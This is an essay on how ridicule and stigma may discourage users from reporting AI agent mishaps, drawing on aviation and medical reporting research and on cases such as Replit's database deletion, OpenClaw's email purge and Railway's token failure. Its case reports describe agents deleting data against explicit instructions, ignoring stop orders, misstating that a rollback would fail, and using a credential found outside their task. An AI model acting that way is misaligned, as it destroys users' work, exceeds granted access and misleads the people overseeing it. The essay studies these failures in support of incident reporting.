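# Ridicule, stigma and the willingness of individuals to report AI agent mishaps

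## Who reports agent failures, to whom, and why it matters

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands, sending email or changing files. Agents sometimes do things their users did not want, and often only the user notices. Companies, researchers and regulators then learn of the failure only if the user tells someone. Strangers online often mock people who do, saying nobody should have trusted the agent. No known study directly measures whether this mockery keeps people quiet and so deprives others of an early warning. The nearest evidence comes from surveys, experiments on embarrassment, and decades of error reporting in hospitals, aviation and rail.

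According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a developer in September 2026 told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to work on copies and leave the originals alone, but it deleted 48,218 of the originals in under two minutes. The developer's Reddit post about it drew more than 1,400 replies, including much scolding for neglecting basic precautions.

### What an agent can reach, and who sees it fail

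The damage an agent can do depends on what its user has connected it to, which may be one folder or a whole disk, an email account, a set of passwords and keys, or a bank account. *How are AI Agents used?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, analysed 177,436 tools that developers published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. Tools that change something outside the agent, for instance by running code or operating a computer, rose from 24% of monthly downloads to 65% over 16 months. Tools for software development and IT made up 90% of downloads. So most of the people who first encounter agent failures probably write software, as do many of those who read their complaints.

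Even at large online services, automated monitors miss many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which humans, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The share that only a human could report is presumably higher for agent mishaps on private machines, because a home laptop has no operations team and a firm of five people may have nobody whose job is to watch for failures.

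The vendor may hold a log of the session, but a command to delete a folder looks much the same in a log whether or not the user wanted the folder gone. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that only the user has some of the facts, such as which accounts and permissions the agent had or what else was on the machine. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware, the model's developer may see nothing. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, give this as a reason to collect reports from everyone along the chain of deployment, not only from developers.

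### Mishaps, near misses and kinds of report

Incident reporting has its own vocabulary, most of it older than AI agents.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mishap | An event in which a deployed agent did something its user did not want, whether or not lasting harm followed | An agent asked to tidy a downloads folder also deletes a tax return |
| Near miss | A mishap that could have caused serious harm, but that somebody or something stopped or reversed in time | An agent begins to erase a shop's customer records and the owner kills the process |
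| Voluntary report | An account of a mishap that no law or contract obliges the person to give | The shop owner describes the episode on a forum |
| Confidential report | A report whose recipient knows who made it but keeps the name from others | The owner writes to a safety office, which publishes the story without the name |
| Anonymous report | A report whose recipient does not know who made it | The owner fills in a web form that asks for no name or address |

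"Mishap" is deliberately broader than the official terms. Sidhu and colleagues note that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and the EU's AI Act both define incidents by harm that has already happened. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, also accepts events that nearly caused harm. Legal duties to report fall on companies and mostly concern serious harm, so almost any report from an ordinary user is voluntary.

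Confidential and anonymous reporting are different, though people often use the terms interchangeably. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in the United States is confidential. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their accounts to NASA, which removes identifying details before adding them to a database. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that funds the system, explains that NASA is not allowed to reveal the reporter's identity to it. *Duke Surgery Patient Safety*, a software application for surgical staff, takes anonymous reports of harmful events and near misses. Anonymity gives reporters stronger protection, but nobody can contact an anonymous reporter to ask which version of the agent was running.

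### Four audiences for a report

A public post reaches other users, who can act on it the same day by making a backup or withdrawing a permission from their own agents, but they cannot examine or repair the agent that failed.

The vendor can do both. OpenAI lets users attach a conversation's identifier to a complaint, which its staff can use to find the matching logs. Ezell and colleagues consider logs central to working out whether a failure came from a vague instruction, a faulty tool or the way the developer built the system. When they wrote, however, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements to store nothing. A user who hesitates for six weeks before reporting a failure may find that the logs are gone. Vendors also tend not to publish what they learn from these reports, and have little to gain from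 doing so.

An incident database collects accounts from many users and vendors so that researchers can look for patterns. It usually lacks the logs and depends heavily on press coverage. Incident 1671 in the AI Incident Database, which concerns an OpenAI model and a user's deleted files in July 2026, groups four reports, including news coverage of the vendor's response. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry on the same deletions in that organisation's monitor, bases its classification on the wording of a news article. The AI Incident Database also accepts submissions from the public, but a incident that a user reports only to the vendor will normally appear in neither collection. If mockery keeps a user off social media, their case may also be missing from both.

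Regulators have powers that the other audiences lack. New York's RAISE Act, passed in 2026, requires developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols and undergo regular audits, and it sets up an office to monitor incidents and enforce the law. Matias and Zhang object that the act selects models by training cost and computing power. They would rather it considered how autonomous a system is, which tools it uses and where people deploy it. If they are right, the regulator will miss much of what agents do on personal machines unless users report it.

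### Ridicule, stigma and sanction

Talk of "blame" runs together three costs that work differently.

Ridicule is public mockery of a person for a mishap they disclosed. It requires the disclosure to be public, comes from strangers, and can start within minutes. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026), a TechRadar article on the September deletion, carried the summary line "A classic case of FAFO, Reddit agrees". FAFO is coarse slang for getting what one's recklessness deserved. The critics also gave advice that would make readers safer, urging the use of version control, software that keeps earlier copies of files.

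Stigma here means a lasting loss of standing among colleagues, clients and managers who know that a person relied on AI or was let down by it. It can occur without anyone criticizing the person openly. For example, a bookkeeper might tell her office that her agent paid an invoice twice, and everyone might be kind about it but give the large accounts to someone else from then on.

A sanction is a formal penalty such as dismissal, loss of a licence or prosecution. The institution that imposes it can also promise to withhold it. For example, the FAA offers limited immunity from enforcement to people who report to ASRS within ten days of an event. No one can make a similar promise that Reddit users won't ridicule someone who reports a mishap.

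The distinction matters because much of the research on reporting comes from workplaces, where people fear bosses, colleagues and the law. Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, describe hospital nurses who fear that a report will trigger punishment. Such findings apply to mockery by strangers only by analogy. A hobbyist whose agent wipes a photo collection has no licence to lose and may have only ridicule to fear, while an employee who posts about a wiped company server could face all three. People can also avoid ridicule by reporting privately to the vendor, which often doesn't protect them from the other two.

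### Near misses as early warnings

Seferian and colleagues explain the reasoning behind incident reporting. Many near misses with the same causes usually come before an event that does major harm. People who were present at a near miss can describe the conditions that led to it in detail they would otherwise soon forget. An organisation that collects these accounts can therefore fix a cause before it leads to major harm.

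The shared-cause premise is easy to believe for agents, at least for one large class of failures. In the September case, the test area contained 614 folders that were pointers to the developer's working files, and the agent followed the pointers while cleaning up. If there had been a complete copy of those files on another disk, the developer would have lost only an afternoon to the same error. In such cases, the user's backups determine whether the error is a near miss or a disaster, and an engineer who wants to correct it can learn as much from the near miss as from the disaster.

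Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether accidents and near misses have the same causes. In *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007) studied Dutch trains that had passed a stop signal and found the same patterns of causes in both. Other researchers have found that minor and severe events at work have different causes.

People often make a stronger claim alongside this one. In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich proposed, based on some 50,000 industrial incidents, that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 events with no injury. Safety managers have drawn this ratio as a triangle or "accident pyramid" ever since. Yorio and Moore (2018) summarise the case against it in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*. Heinrich's original data are not available, so nobody can check the ratio. A study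 in health care found no fixed ratio. One critic, Manuele, argues that fatal accidents often happen without smaller ones beforehand, so reducing the number of small accidents does not necessarily reduce deaths in proportion.

Yorio and Moore then used data from more than 25,000 American mines between 2000 and 2012 to test whether the events at a mine in one year predicted a death there in the next. Mines with more of the less severe events had a higher probability of a fatality the following year. Whether the effects shrank step by step with severity, as a triangle requires, depended on how the researchers sorted the injuries. Even the bottom tier, where nobody was hurt, held events that mines must report by law, such as unplanned roof falls and fires that burned for more than 30 minutes.

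The early-warning argument requires only that some serious failures have causes that also produce milder, more frequent ones, and that somebody mentions the milder ones. It does not depend on the pyramid or on a constant ratio between minor and serious failures. Some disasters might still come without warning, because an agent might fail badly in a way that has no mild version for users to report.

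### What a count of reports can and cannot show

If near misses outnumber harmful failures among AI agents, the public record shows the opposite. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), whose employer sells agent-security products, collected 487 public disclosures from 2022 to September 2026. In 92 of them something went wrong without an attacker, and 87 of those 92 involved real harm. Nearly half of the 92 concern physical machines that do not run on generative AI, but harm was also involved in 34 of the 38 cases where a generative system itself acted. This is probably because people seldom publish failures that did no harm, rather than because agents do harm in nine out of ten failures that involve no attacker. Health workers show a similar tendency. In *Fix and forget or fix and report*, a qualitative study, staff who met a problem they could fix nearly always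 fixed it and moved on without filing a report. Aviation and other high-risk industries collect reports of near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

The general difficulty is that a number of reports is a product of several things:

reports = uses of agents × mishaps per use × share of mishaps that people report

The last term is the reporting rate, and outsiders rarely know any of the three. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of agent products, describes how little developers make public about where and how agents are deployed. Suppose users have 1,000 mishaps in a month and report 10% of them, or 100. A year later, use and mishaps have both doubled, but the reporting rate has dropped to 4%, so there are only 80 reports. A vendor comparing the two totals could conclude that its agent had become safer. From the count alone, the vendor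 can't tell whether reports fell because ridicule grew or because the software improved. A rise is just as hard to interpret, since it may reflect more users, more press interest or a friendlier forum.

Some people and some failures are more likely to get into print, which also changes the mix of reports. Kumar and colleagues tested how much their results depended on a few prolific publishers. Among the 336 records in which a generative system acted, 24% involved real harm. That share rose to 31% when they excluded a single research website and to 40% when they excluded the ten largest sources. They therefore decline to estimate from their catalogue how often agents fail. The FAA similarly considers ASRS reports generally unfit for measuring trends but potentially very effective for finding hazards and the precursors of accidents.

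Finding a hazard takes only one good report, so a drop in the reporting rate matters most when few people have seen the problem. If 100 people run into the same fault and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, someone almost certainly will, and halving that chance to 5% still leaves the probability of at least one report above 99%. If only five people run into the fault, the same halving lowers the probability from 41% to 23%. These figures hold only if each person decides independently. They are probably too optimistic, since the other four may read a thread mocking the first person to report before they decide whether to post.

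## Case reports: people who disclosed agent failures in public

Some people post about agent failures despite the risk of ridicule. Between July 2025 and September 2026, four of them gave enough detail for readers to follow events from the agent's mistake to the replies and, in two cases, to the changes the vendor made. Three used their own names, and the fourth was a developer posting on Reddit.

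### Jason Lemkin and Replit, July 2025

Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run online software businesses. He posted on social media as he tried out Replit, a platform where an agent writes programs from users' descriptions. According to Fortune, he had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning nothing on the live system should change. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent produced messages describing unauthorised commands and a breach of his instruction to wait for approval. It also wrongly told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data himself.

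He wrote angrily about the product. He accepted that every tool has flaws, but asked how anyone could "use it in production if it ignores all orders and deletes your database". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on X that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate the database a programmer experiments on from the one customers rely on. The company also improved its rollback system and began work on a planning-only mode, in which a user can discuss changes with the agent but the agent cannot make them. Fortune covers this exchange closely but does not describe how other readers reacted, so the case is better evidence of how vendors respond than of ridicule.

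Lemkin later called the episode "important steps on a journey" and said that software built this way was not yet ready for many commercial uses. When asked to reflect, he said he would have challenged the agent's claim that the data was gone. That is a useful warning for other users. An engineer at Replit reading a list of executed commands could easily have missed the problem, because the agent made the misleading claim in the chat.

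### Summer Yue and OpenClaw, February 2026

OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers and direct by chat message. Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. It started deleting emails anyway. The programmer Willison (2026) reproduced her account on his weblog, with a screenshot that covers about three minutes of the exchange. Yue asks the agent what it is doing, tells it not to do that, tells it to stop, and then repeats the order in capitals, while the agent keeps issuing commands, one of them under the comment "Nuclear option". She could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

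Yue worked out why the first instruction had failed. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. In an agent's session, that text includes the user's instructions, the agent's commands and their output, which here included a great deal of email. When the total nears the limit, the software around the model replaces the older text with a shorter summary, a process called compaction. The model no longer has the original wording, so an instruction survives only if the summary includes it. The summary omitted Yue's instruction to wait but evidently kept the task of clearing the inbox.

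She had tested the same arrangement on a small "toy" inbox, where it worked well. The test could not have exposed the problem, because a short session ends before compaction begins. Anyone who tries an agent on a small sample before giving it a full-sized task is open to the same failure, and a reader of her post could have withdrawn their own agent's permission to delete mail that day. The agent also ignored her later messages, which looks like a second fault, because those messages were too recent for compaction to explain it.

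Yue mocked herself before others could. She began her account with "Nothing humbles you like telling your OpenClaw 'confirm before acting'" and ended it with a facepalm emoji. People who work on AI safety probably have more to lose from such a story than most, and self-mockery is one way to limit the damage. It is hard to judge whether it did so here, because Willison quotes her without recording the replies. He also doesn't mention any change to OpenClaw.

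### Jer Crane, PocketOS and Railway, April 2026

Crane runs PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The company kept its data with Railway, a hosting provider, and wrote code with Cursor, a programming tool that was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While working on an unrelated problem, the agent set out to delete a storage volume. It needed a token, which works like a password between programs, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway's system accepted it for every command on the account. In nine seconds, by Crane's account, a single request deleted the live production database and seemed to delete the backups too.

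Crane made the story public on X, where he posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* as lifeof_jer. He addressed founders, engineering leaders and reporters who cover AI infrastructure, and said the real story was "systemic failures across two heavily-marketed vendors". HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* notes that he also listed earlier failures that other people had made public. One was a deletion that reportedly cost $57,000, and in another a user watched a dissertation disappear along with operating-system files and applications. Those earlier posts let Crane argue that his loss was part of a pattern.

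Railway answered quickly. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote on the company's blog that readers had probably seen the post "in the last day" and that Railway had already recovered the database with all of the customer's data. He also explained what had gone wrong on Railway's side:

- A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind. The same deletion through the API, the interface that other programs use, took effect at once and nobody could undo it.
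- Railway offered tokens with narrower powers, but the screen for creating one did not make clear which to choose, and the easiest path produced a token with the widest access possible.
- Deleting the volume also marked its backups as deleted, so they looked unavailable to the customer. Railway keeps separate disaster copies at another site.

Within the week, Railway had changed the API so that deletions wait 48 hours and can be reversed, and had added a delay to the deletion of backups. It also promised to review the token screen. The account agrees with most of Crane's complaint about tokens but contradicts him on the backups, about which Railway's own display had misled him. HotHardware was still reporting an estimated three months of lost data, which suggests how easily an alarming first version of a story can keep circulating after it has been corrected.

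Crane then argued his case on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, in a long and mostly unfriendly thread about his post. He said that his company had followed Cursor's rules and trusted the backups of a widely used provider, and that "we just want people to know". When a commenter called him an "AI slopper", he cheerfully adopted the name and thanked the commenter for the "kind words from a human". He also supported a suggestion in the thread that every destructive action should need a human's approval.

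### The developer who lost 48,000 files, September 2026

In September, Claude Code deleted a developer's working files during the last of eleven repair jobs on software for analysing historical stock-option prices. The first ten had gone smoothly. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", a copy of the project on which the agent could test its fixes safely. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, reconstructs what followed from the developer's own analysis. The existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new one to clear out the old copy. According to its log, the new script deleted 55,550 files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. It also reached the folder where Git, a version-control program, stores the project's history. InternetUA adds that Git could still list thousands of file names afterwards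 but no longer had their contents.

The developer disclosed the technical cause and the embarrassing fact that no up-to-date copy existed on a remote server. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss.

The story that the developer was "roasted" comes from a bot that summarises long discussions on the Reddit forum. According to InternetUA's account of the summary, everyone was laughing at the agent's frank message about having broken something, but the community was unanimous in harshly criticising the developer for neglecting basic practice. Unanimity is unlikely among so many people, and some were trying to help by suggesting file-recovery programs and the shadow copies that Windows can keep of older files.

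The post later disappeared from the forum, probably because it contained a photograph of a screen, so its removal should not count as an effect of ridicule. The removal also did not stop the story from spreading. On 25 September, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* described the post as deleted, and over the next four days other outlets reported the story in English, Russian and Ukrainian. Even SC Media UK's brief summary, *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, included both the cause and the criticism about missing backups.

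Antipov, InternetUA and SC Media UK mention no fix by Anthropic, but Antipov does point to a gap in the product. Claude Code has a sandbox that restricts which files the agent's commands can reach, but the built-in version does not work on Windows without WSL2, an add-on that runs Linux inside Windows. The forum was right about backups, but a verdict about "basic practice" leaves out that a developer on plain Windows also lacked a protection that Anthropic's own documentation describes.

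The developer's username did not fully conceal their identity, because the agent's message, which Antipov and InternetUA both quote, opened with the developer's first name.

### Sorting the replies to Crane

A reputation for having been roasted is weak evidence of how much of a discussion was mockery, so the table gives a rough count for Crane's case. It covers the first 50 comments, in page order, in a copy of the Hacker News thread from 28 April 2026, leaving out one by Crane. Each comment is counted once, under its main point.

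| Main point of the comment | Number of 50 | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical advice or discussion | 19 | Keep a copy of the database with a second provider |
| Mockery or blame of Crane | 14 | "Guy gives non-deterministic software root access" |
| Blame of a vendor | 5 | Railway should have made the token's powers clear |
| Sympathy for Crane or defence of his post | 3 | The point of the post was to warn others |
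| Other | 9 | Doubts about whether the company was real |

The categories are not sharply divided, and someone else sorting the same comments might classify a handful differently. The order of the page also matters because a few long exchanges near the top supply much of the sample. All the comments come from one thread on a site where programmers talk to each other.

To the critics' credit, technical comments were the largest group. Readers could learn from them to restrict tokens, delay deletions and keep backups out of reach of anything that might delete the original. One commenter told users of a Google database service to check a particular setting. Another, who blamed Crane as well as the vendors, called the discovery about Railway's backups a mistake to learn from.

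Besides the 14 comments counted as hostile in the table, another six faulted Crane in passing, so 20 of the 50 criticized him. Of the five commenters who mainly blamed a vendor, most criticized him first, and two called him an idiot. Only three comments mainly took his side.

At least six of the 14 objected that Crane blamed Cursor and Railway while accepting no fault of his own. One reader said they kept reading for the part where he took responsibility, "then I got to the end". Others mocked him because the post read as if an AI had written it. So some of the scorn was about how Crane told the story, and a more self-critical post might have drawn less of it. That is some comfort to users who are ready to admit a mistake, but less to those who honestly believe the product was at fault, whose reports vendors most need.

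Some reactions went beyond ridicule. Early in the thread, a commenter suggested that the post was outrage bait and that the company might be made up. Others then dug up old news items about PocketOS, and one looked up when its web domain was registered. Another accused Crane of lying about the mode the agent had been running in. One commenter vowed never to trust data to a company that responded to a failure like this, and another said they would not take Crane seriously "in any professional context". Those remarks are closer to stigma, and they could cost money for a firm whose business depends on looking after customers' data.

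Other people in the thread described their own mishaps. A Railway customer said they had asked the company's agent to enlarge a database volume. The data disappeared, and the new volume was in the United States instead of Europe. Two commenters said they had seen models make changes in "plan mode", when they should only have been planning. Someone new to Claude Code had tested whether it could find its own access key inside a restricted environment, and after a couple of minutes it did. This person deleted the keys but admitted, "I'm as bad as anyone else", and said they still hadn't fixed the problem.

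The replies to these accounts were much kinder. Someone asked the Railway customer why they stayed with such a provider. Someone else told the person who had tested the key that they had done nothing wrong, because they had checked their assumption before anything broke, and contrasted them with Crane. So people were willing to report their own mishaps in a thread full of scorn for a man who had reported his. But they were commenting under usernames, several levels down, had much less at stake than he did, and were not the target of the scorn.

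### Other disclosures, named and unnamed

After Claude Code deleted a production setup that held 2.5 years of records, Alexey Grigorev wrote his own post-mortem, an analysis of what caused the failure. A link to the news on Lemmy, a Reddit-like forum, drew 294 comments under the headline *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*. In an older Hacker News thread from December 2025, *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac*, part of the discussion became an argument about containers, which isolate a program from the rest of a computer.

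Two more deletions became news in August 2026, both covered by Tom's Hardware. *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that an automatic switch to an older model may have contributed to the failure. *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home folder for a temporary backup, tried to undo its error by wiping everything, and then wrote "Sorry, typo". These faults differ from the folder pointers that caught the developer in September and from Crane's over-powerful token, so someone who had read every earlier story would still have learned something from them.

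William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, is the clearest case of a person who went public mainly to warn others. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that in November 2026 Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. Baude recovered the files through Dropbox, which makes this a near miss, and shared the story as a public service announcement. His warning is valuable because he was doing a routine task rather than running a company's servers, and most people would not think to back up their files before renumbering pages.

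Nobody involved in the deletion of a Swedish television series gave their name. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* relays an October 2026 report in the newspaper Aftonbladet, whose sources said that an agent with access to the production server had deleted the finished season of *The Challenge*. The programme director blamed a failed backup system. TV4, the channel that had commissioned the series, investigated and attributed the loss to "the human factor", not AI. The editors still had the raw footage but had to cut the whole season again. If the sources are right, the public knows about the agent only because some people spoke to a newspaper anonymously. Their reasons are unknown. Employees who contradict their employer's explanation risk their jobs, which may matter much more to them than what strangers on the internet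 think.

A user who had lost a week's work reported it on Google's forum for AI developers instead. In the thread, *Claude deleted my one week work!*, the user quoted the agent's message that it had deleted an entire project folder while trying to remove a smaller one. In reply, the user received an apology, word that staff had passed the matter to internal teams, and a recommendation to file a bug report through Antigravity, Google's coding tool. This was almost the opposite of the response to Crane, whose mishap was much the same. One thread is weak evidence about the forum as a whole. The user also probably warned far fewer people than Crane did, since others have little reason to read a vendor's support pages until something goes wrong for them.

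### What posters gained and what it cost them

The responses from Replit and Railway are the strongest argument for going public. Masad promised changes after Lemkin's posts, and Railway altered its API within the week. A private complaint might have achieved the same, but Railway's earlier conduct gives reasons for doubt. The company already gave its website users 48 hours to undo a deletion but had not extended this to the API, so it knew how to build the protection and had not treated the gap as urgent. According to one commenter's paraphrase of his post, Crane also complained that Railway's chief executive had not responded to him.

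All of these fixes were to the systems around the agent. Replit separated its databases and Railway delayed its deletions. Neither change makes a model less likely to issue the wrong command, but both make the command less harmful, whichever model issues it and whatever the reason. Railway's other customers therefore also benefited from the delay, without the public exposure and abuse that Crane took.

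Public attention did not always lead to a fix. The September developer's thread was far longer than most, but Antipov, InternetUA and SC Media UK reported no change by the vendor. Perhaps it helped that Lemkin and Crane were founders who wrote under their own names and could point to their businesses. It may also have mattered that Replit and Railway could fix the immediate cause with ordinary software, whereas stopping a coding agent from ever writing a bad clean-up script is much harder. There are too few cases to separate the two explanations.

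Practical help was less consistent. Railway restored Crane's data, Lemkin recovered his own, and Baude had Dropbox. Lemkin's and Crane's first public accounts made the loss sound more permanent than it was, because both had relied on what the software displayed. This weakens public posts as evidence and makes some of the scepticism in the replies reasonable. The sceptics in Crane's thread, however, mostly doubted his honesty and competence. Railway discovered that the backups still existed only because it had access to its own systems.

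Lemkin, speaking to Fortune, and Crane, replying to his critics, both sounded undeterred, and neither expressed regret about posting. But they made these remarks while their stories were still news and they were still arguing their case, so the remarks are little evidence of whether either would post again, or of what an employee of theirs would do after seeing the reaction.

### Who is missing from these cases

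These case reports include only people who disclosed a failure or told someone who then did, so they cannot show how many others read a thread like Crane's and kept quiet. New stories appeared steadily through August, September and November 2026, which shows that ridicule has not stopped disclosure altogether. It may still have lowered the reporting rate, since growing use of agents could hide the decline.

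The best-known posters are also unrepresentative of ordinary users. Lemkin founded a community of software businesses, Yue researches AI alignment, Crane runs a company and Baude is a professor. A few hundred rude comments are unlikely to destroy their reputations, and a chief executive or reporter may well answer their posts. A junior programmer who wipes a client's server can expect less help and has more reason to fear that posting about it will hurt them in their next job interview. The September developer comes closest to that position, but coverage of that developer stops after the week of the post.

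The well-known cases also skew toward dramatic mishaps. Agents make headlines when they delete 48,000 files in 103 seconds or write "Sorry, typo" after wiping a home folder, but not when they drop one instruction during compaction and archive a dozen emails too many, even though the same cause emptied Yue's inbox. Hostile threads are probably over-represented too, because arguments keep a post visible. Someone who reports a small failure to a small forum may get two polite answers and no press coverage, which would make the typical experience of disclosing a mishap milder than these cases suggest. But a person deciding whether to post has most likely seen only the famous threads, and their expectation of how strangers will treat them comes from those threads.

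## Theory: how ridicule could change what gets reported

A person whose agent has just deleted something has to decide whether to tell anyone. A simple way to model that decision is to suppose that they report if

V + pF > T + qR

The benefits of reporting are on the left. V is the private benefit, such as help with recovering the files, p is the chance that the report leads to a fix, and F is what the fix would be worth to the person reporting. The drawbacks are on the right. T is the effort of reporting, q is the chance of ridicule, and R is how much the ridicule would hurt. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative.

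### When it makes sense to keep quiet

If V = 2, p = 0.1, F = 20, T = 1 and R = 10, the gains from reporting are 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 4. When the chance of ridicule, q, is 0.2, the losses are 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3, so the person reports. When q is 0.5, the losses are 6 and the person keeps quiet, although the failure is the same and a report would be just as useful to the vendor. The gains and losses are equal at q = 0.3.

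An anonymous form removes qR, because strangers can't mock a person they can't identify, but it also removes V, because nobody can send that person help. If p stays at 0.1, the expected gain from a possible fix is 2 and the effort is 1, so the person reports again. But p may well fall, because nobody can ask an anonymous reporter follow-up questions, and in this example the form stops being worth the effort once p reaches 0.05.

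The rule may also explain why founders appear so often among people who go public. If a founder's complaint has a 50% chance of getting a fix, the gains are 2 + 0.5 × 20 = 12, which exceeds the costs of 11 even when ridicule is certain. A hobbyist whose complaint has a 1% chance gains only 2.2 and will keep quiet if the chance of ridicule is above 12%. The same amount of ridicule could therefore silence most hobbyists without deterring founders.

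F includes only the fix's value to the person reporting. At q = 0.5, the expected benefit to that person is 2 units too small to make reporting worthwhile. If 1,000 other users would each value the fix at 20, a report with a 10% chance of producing it is worth 2,000 to them, but that value affects the decision only if the person cares about warning others, as Baude evidently did.

People don't do this arithmetic before posting. They guess at q and R, and the famous threads probably make their guesses too high. Fear of ridicule keeps people quiet even when it is exaggerated. Some people enjoy an argument or the attention, so R may be close to zero for them.

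### How ridicule changes the mix and timing of reports

People who made an obvious mistake have more reason to expect ridicule than people whose agent disobeyed them. Suppose that in 600 of 1,000 mishaps the user made an obvious mistake, such as keeping no backup, and in the other 400 the agent ignored a clear instruction. At first users report 10% of each kind. Ridicule then cuts the rate to 2% for obvious mistakes and 6% for ignored instructions.

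| Kind of mishap (illustrative) | Mishaps | Reports at 10% | Reporting rate after ridicule | Reports after ridicule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible user error | 600 | 60 | 2% | 12 |
| Ignored instruction | 400 | 40 | 6% | 24 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 3.6% | 36 |

The number of reports falls from 100 to 36, and the share involving user error falls from 60% to 33%. A vendor that treated the 36 reports as representative would think ignored instructions were twice as common as user errors, when they are a third less common. It might then focus on making the model more obedient and neglect protections for people who make mistakes, such as a warning when a folder has no backup. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions was a protection of that kind. A vendor could correct for the difference if it knew the two reporting rates, but vendors will almost never know them.

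The vendor has lost 16 of its 40 reports of ignored instructions, although a defender of ridicule might still prefer the smaller pile because two-thirds of it concerns faults in the agent. The two kinds of report are also hard to separate in practice. Crane had decided not to keep a recent backup outside Railway, but Railway had also not made clear what his token could do. If people in his position keep quiet because of the missing backup, the problem with the token also goes unreported.

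Ridicule could also change what people put in their reports. A user who expects scorn might not mention having turned off the prompts that ask for approval, and an engineer would then look for a fault in the model that isn't there. But leaving out an embarrassing detail can bring scorn too. Several of Crane's critics were annoyed because he admitted so little.

A lower reporting rate also delays the discovery of a fault. Suppose, again for illustration, that a fault affects 50 people a month and the vendor notices it only after five reports, because its staff take the first few for user mistakes. At a 10% reporting rate, the vendor gets five reports a month and notices after one month, when 50 people have been affected. At 2%, it gets one report a month and notices after five months, when 250 have been affected. These are averages, so either wait could be shorter or longer by chance. If the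 staff shared the critics' low opinion of users and wanted ten reports before investigating, the wait at 2% would be ten months.

### Why onlookers blame the user

People who know how something ended tend to think the ending was easier to foresee than it was, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (a 2003 reprint of a 1975 paper), Fischhoff tested this by giving students short passages about unfamiliar events, including a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students read only the passage. Others were also told that one of four possible outcomes had happened, whether or not it had. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage. Students told no outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Being told an outcome raised its apparent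 likelihood in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, and roughly doubled the odds.

Being told the outcome also changed which facts the students thought important. They were largely unaware of these effects, and in further experiments they overestimated both what they would have known without being told the outcome and what other people had known. Something similar probably happens to readers of a deletion story. Before September's deletion, the developer had watched the agent finish ten repair jobs without trouble. A reader who starts with the 48,218 missing files sees the lack of a backup first, and may honestly believe that anyone would have noticed it in time.

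People may be able to correct for hindsight if somebody asks them to. In the 2022 experiment *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who first judged with knowledge of the outcome rated it 59% likely on average. When they then judged as if they didn't know the outcome, they lowered the figure to 49%, about what people who didn't know it usually gave. That is more encouraging than Fischhoff's results, but nobody in a comment thread is likely to ask people to do this.

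The size of the loss also matters. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigators are human too* that people held hospital staff somewhat more responsible for the same error when the patient died than when the patient came to little or no harm. Near misses should therefore attract less scorn than disasters, which is good for early warning. But participants rated the errors as highly avoidable whatever the outcome, so someone who reports a near miss can still expect to be told it was preventable.

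Onlookers may also have a motive for blaming the user. The psychologist Elaine Walster proposed in 1966 that people assign more responsibility for an accident when its consequences are worse, because it is frightening to think that a serious misfortune could happen to anyone at random. Kelly Shaver could not reproduce Walster's result and in 1970 offered a different account, called defensive attribution. Shaver proposed that observers are more lenient toward people who resemble them, because they would not want to blame themselves if the same thing happened to them, and blame people who seem different more heavily.

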